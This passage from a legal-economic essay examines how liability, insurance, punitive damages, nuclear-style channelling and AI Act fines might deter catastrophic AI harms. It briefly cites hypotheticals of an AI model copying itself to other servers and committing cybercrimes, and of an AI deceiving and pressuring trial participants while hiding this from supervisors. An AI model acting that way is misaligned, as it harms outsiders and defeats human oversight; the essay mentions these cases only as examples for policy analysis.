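Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. A company that can pay only part of the loss minimises the cost of care plus the part it would bear, so it stops spending on safety once another euro saves it less than a euro. At that point, another euro spent by the US company would still save society about €33, because the company bears at most a tenth of the loss and has only a 30% chance of having to pay.

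Such a company may also engage in an activity that it should avoid entirely. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant. The plant could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company builds it because it can ignore any losses above $100 million.

It also has little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have paid. For the US company, that share would be 90% if it bought full cover.

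Compulsory insurance solves this only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Suppose an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover. Without insurance, it might train its operators well to protect its $200 million. Once insured, it may train them less, unless the insurer can check the training and set the premium accordingly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion in a later model. This is a serious difficulty for AI because it is harder for an insurer to check whether a developer has tested a model well enough than whether a factory has sprinklers.

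Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of money, but this would keep out some companies that ought to be allowed to operate. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A company could easily afford that without holding millions. A similar rule for AI would favour Google over a European start-up.

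The biggest developers are rich by ordinary standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. If the US company in case C could pay €130 billion, the safeguard would be worth €39 million to it instead of €15 million. Its owners would also lose whatever else the company was worth. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so if it went bankrupt, victims might have to share what was left with its suppliers. A small developer, or a university group that publishes an open model, could pay hardly anything.

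Lack of money is only one reason developers may be less careful than they should be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the possibility that a government would rescue a company it considered too important to fail. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can often use the results for free. The formula includes none of these factors, and all of them could make €15 million an overestimate. A company's concern for its reputation, or its employees' wish not to help kill anyone, could make it more careful.

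### Smaller accidents, court files and insurers

Supporters of liability can reply that the same safeguard may also prevent smaller attacks, whose victims the company could compensate in full. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a €5 billion cyberattack by 2 percentage points. At the same 30% chance of a successful claim, this would save the company another €30 million in expected compensation, for a total of €45 million. The company would then pay for a €40 million safeguard mainly because of the cyberattack, and would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

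This works only where the two risks have common causes. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers does nothing to prevent a biological attack. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to eliminate small, visible failures without doing much about catastrophic risk. Losing those failures might even make things worse, because they can warn people that a model is dangerous.

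A lawsuit over a small accident can also make safety information public. If the family in case B gets the US company's test results, those results may show that managers knew agents built on the model ignored safety limits. Investors, customers and the AI Office would want to know that, and the company might fix the problem to avoid more questions. But judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and companies can settle before they have to disclose anything. A company with damaging files has more reason to settle, so the most useful information may never become public.

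Insurers could make demands of a company before any accident by inspecting it, refusing to cover it until it improves, or charging it less if it is careful. Car insurers have also funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout contrasts these successes with cases in which insurers charged too little to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

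Trout expects insurers to do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and the victims would not be the company's customers. Buyers may abandon a company whose products hurt them, but they have less reason to punish it for hurting strangers. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims in Case C are also strangers, but the harm starts with a deliberate attack. Trout points out that people who intend to cause harm cannot insure against it, and that "Insurers will never replace the police." An insurer could therefore influence the US company's safeguards but not the attacker.

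Trout does not expect the ordinary insurance market to take on this role, and recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be checking itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but that company did not fund the research.

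### Evidence from other industries

Bertolini doubted that liability rules make products much safer, and research on ordinary products gives him some support. Trout's review finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. More liability can also either increase or reduce innovation. A 1993 study of US manufacturers by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies spent more on product research as their liability costs rose, but spent less once those costs became very high.

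The evidence is clearer for environmental damage, where the victims are often not customers. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied US industries whose workers faced long-term health hazards. They found in 1990 that companies had moved dangerous work into small firms, which would have little money if workers later fell ill and sued. Shavell's model predicts this behaviour. The finding also suggests that a large AI company facing strict liability might put its riskiest products into a poorly funded subsidiary. Lawmakers could respond by making the parent company liable too, one of the remedies Shavell discusses.

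Judson Boomhower's 2019 study concerns a requirement that oil and gas producers in Texas provide financial security against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the business, and pollution fell. The largest producers, which could already pay for the damage they caused, hardly changed their output.

Boomhower's result is probably the best evidence that compulsory insurance can make companies more careful. But a leaking well is a familiar risk that inspectors can see, with a limited cost. AI developers have lost too few injury cases for anyone to run a similar test on them. The studies give good reason to think that developers would respond to liability for boilers and light fittings, but less guidance on how they would respond to liability for an attack that has never happened and that no insurer could cover in full.

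### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* accepts that ordinary compensation does little to deter catastrophic risk, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A court could not enforce its judgment against a bankrupt company, and a sufficiently bad disaster might leave no functioning court. Weil would therefore make developers pay before such a disaster, when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The victims would receive punitive damages on top of compensation for their own losses.

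In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

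A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one. In the formula, Weil replaces one loss larger than A with several losses that are each smaller than A.

The calculation works only if every dangerous system first causes a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. If one in four does, the developer expects to pay $500 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A court would have to award $8 billion for the expected payment to match the risk, and many companies could not pay that either. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly if such small accidents are unlikely. He also wants the award to depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would help prevent the large one. This partly answers the worry that companies would fix only visible failures.

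It is also hard to see how a court would arrive at 0.2%. Weil replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk, including a regulator, has to estimate it, and that a court at least has evidence from an actual failure. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation. But a regulator that overestimates a risk might require an unnecessary test, whereas a jury that chose 2% instead of 0.2% would add $18 billion to the damages.

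Even US law would have to change. Courts there usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. Each participant in the example would receive 200 times their loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could remove these limits. He would also require developers to hold more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk by Weil on the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

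### Why the idea fits badly with EU law

In most EU countries, damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the accident, and no better. The participants in Weil's example would receive $2 billion for a catastrophe that never happened. A German or French court would probably regard that payment as a fine, which only the state may impose.

EU legislation mostly follows the same principle. Like the Representative Actions Directive, the 2014 directive on competition claims rules out punitive damages, and it says that victims must receive full compensation but no more. The Court of Justice has similarly held that compensation under data protection law is not meant to punish.

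A victim could not easily get round this by suing in America. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. EU rules on which country's law applies also let courts in the EU refuse to apply a foreign law that would lead to excessive punitive damages.

There are some exceptions. Irish courts can award exemplary damages for outrageous conduct, and Italy's highest court accepted in 2017 that Italian courts may sometimes enforce foreign punitive awards. The Court of Justice has held that member states may allow punitive damages for sex discrimination, though they do not have to. Weil's proposal goes much further, because a developer could owe billions without having acted outrageously or even carelessly. EU lawmakers who liked his reasoning would find it easier to charge companies for dangerous conduct through fines or insurance premiums.

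### Nuclear power as a precedent

Lawmakers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but could not insure themselves against the worst accidents. They made the plant's operator liable for accidents even when it was not at fault. Victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. The law usually limits what the operator must pay, and the operator must have insurance or other security for that amount. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that private insurance alone cannot fully cover risks on this scale.

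The Paris Convention, which binds France, Germany, Spain and several other EU countries, follows this pattern. Since 2022 it has required countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million, with public money available for some losses above that. Countries can require more, and Germany sets no limit on the operator's liability. The convention excuses operators for damage caused by war but not by terrorists, so the relatives in case C would have a much simpler claim if the attacker had blown up a reactor.

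Trout proposed a similar system for AI in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most capable models would be the only companies liable to victims of certain catastrophes. They would be liable even if they were not at fault, but only up to a limit. In case C, the relatives would know whom to sue and would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Integrators would no longer need to insure against the same catastrophe, which should leave insurers more money to cover the developer.

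A low limit could make developers less careful than they are now. If the US company had to pay at most €700 million, the safeguard would be worth only €700,000 to it, even if victims were certain to win. The safeguard would be worth more than the original €15 million only if the limit exceeded €15 billion. To avoid this problem, the 2024 paper proposes setting the limit well above what the developer could otherwise pay and requiring insurance. That is sensible in principle, but it depends on insurers being willing to provide the cover.

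According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance the nuclear industry can obtain. Operators also contribute to a common fund if any of them has a serious accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. *Catastrophic Liability* describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it compares, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

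Weil rejects the comparison. Under Price-Anderson, the public bears the losses above the limit, which he thinks makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal or gas. Nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable model equally safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

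His objection is convincing for a limit close to €700 million, but less convincing for one that exceeds the developer's total assets. A company with €50 billion has no more to lose under unlimited liability than under a limit of €100 billion. Defining the accident is probably the harder problem. People can usually tell when a reactor has released radiation and which plant it came from. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. If the attacker in case C used two companies' models and a university's open model, channelling alone would not determine which developer should pay.

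### AI insurance in 2026

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, suggests that the insurance market is far from covering such a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this is not a careful estimate. But Anthropic has good reason to find out what insurance it can buy.

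Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with copyright owners. That loss was much smaller than a catastrophic one would be, and a copyright claim is easier to price than a terrorist attack.

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that US insurers can add to business liability policies. The first excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The second excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injuries and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Jergler that more insurers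 were seeking state regulators' permission to use the clauses, and that she expected many to adopt them soon.

These are American clauses, but similar ones in Europe would be a serious problem for integrators. In case B, the heating company's ordinary policy might not cover the burst boiler, even though its contract with the US company leaves it bearing most of the loss. The family would then depend on the heating company's own assets or a successful claim against the US company. Bertolini's plan, which relies on integrators to insure themselves, would also be much harder to carry out.

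Excluding AI from insurance cover could make some companies more careful, since they would have to bear the losses themselves. This follows from Shavell's point that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is. But a small company that couldn't pay for an accident anyway would not have this incentive, and its victims would go uncompensated. Supporters of AI worry instead that businesses will use less of it if they cannot insure it. Allen (2026) makes this argument in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* and proposes four US policies to develop the AI insurance market.

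### Fines and supervision under the AI Act

The Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the AI Act intentionally or carelessly, even if nobody has been hurt. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market.

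Suppose the AI Act requires the safeguard in case C and the US company has an annual turnover of €60 billion. That turnover is realistic for a leading developer, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The maximum fine would be €1.8 billion. If leaving out the safeguard carried a 10% chance of a fine half that size, the company would expect to lose €90 million, six times the €15 million it would expect to save in compensation. The result depends most on the chance of being caught. The expected fine would match the €500 million that the safeguard is worth to society if the company faced about a 28% chance of paying the maximum.

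| | Compensation | AI Act fine |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Somebody has suffered damage | The provider has broken the Act |
| Who starts the case | Victims, or an organisation acting for them | The Commission |
| Most the company can lose | Everything it has | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Precautions it encourages | Any that would reduce expected compensation | Those that the Act requires |
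| Who receives the money | The victims | The EU budget |

Fines cannot replace compensation, as Benifei argued. They also deter differently, because a provider that complies with the Act pays none, however dangerous its model remains. Shavell argues that under safety regulation in general, a company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. Regulation is also limited by what the regulator knows, and Weil thinks the companies training the most capable models will always know more about them than officials do.

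However, a court can rule on liability for a catastrophe only after it has happened, so deterrence depends on the company taking that distant possibility seriously years earlier. A Commission order to restrict a model can take effect before a catastrophe happens. But if providers come to believe the Commission will never impose a large fine, the 10% in the example will fall towards zero.

Commission enforcement and private lawsuits can also support each other. A Commission investigation could produce evidence that helps victims win, which raises q. A lawsuit could reveal a breach the Commission had missed, which makes a fine more likely.

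### The proposed directive's review clause and case C

The proposed directive would have raised q by making causation easier to prove, but it would not have increased the damages or the money available. Suppose it had raised the relatives' chance of winning in case C from 30% to 40%. The safeguard would then have been worth €20 million to the US company instead of €15 million. That may overstate the effect, because the relatives would still have had to prove fault.

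The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive mainly to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other products, and to let businesses know what to expect, rather than to prevent catastrophes. It estimated the economic benefits at about €500 million to €1.1 billion, based on growth in the AI market. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) noted that most of the AI systems likely to challenge liability rules were not yet on sale, and that there were no court cases about them.

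The Commission had left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. Article 5 of the directive required the Commission to report, five years after the deadline for national laws, on whether "operators of certain AI systems" should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance. Member states would have had two years to pass those laws, so even if Parliament and the governments had adopted the directive at the end of 2025, the report would not have been due until about the end of 2032.

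It might not have helped the relatives even then. The clause referred to operators of AI systems, and the US company could have argued that it only supplied a model. That argument would have been weak in case C, because a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets people use it directly is probably an operator in the ordinary sense. It would have been stronger for a developer that had published its model's weights. The review also committed the Commission only to study the question. Any new liability rule would have needed another proposal and more negotiations with governments that had disliked the first one.

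The clause at least put strict liability and insurance on the EU's agenda, but it disappeared when the Commission withdrew the directive. The Commission's next scheduled occasion to consider how well victims of AI are protected is the evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, due in December 2030. Until then, the US company in case C can decide how much insurance to buy.
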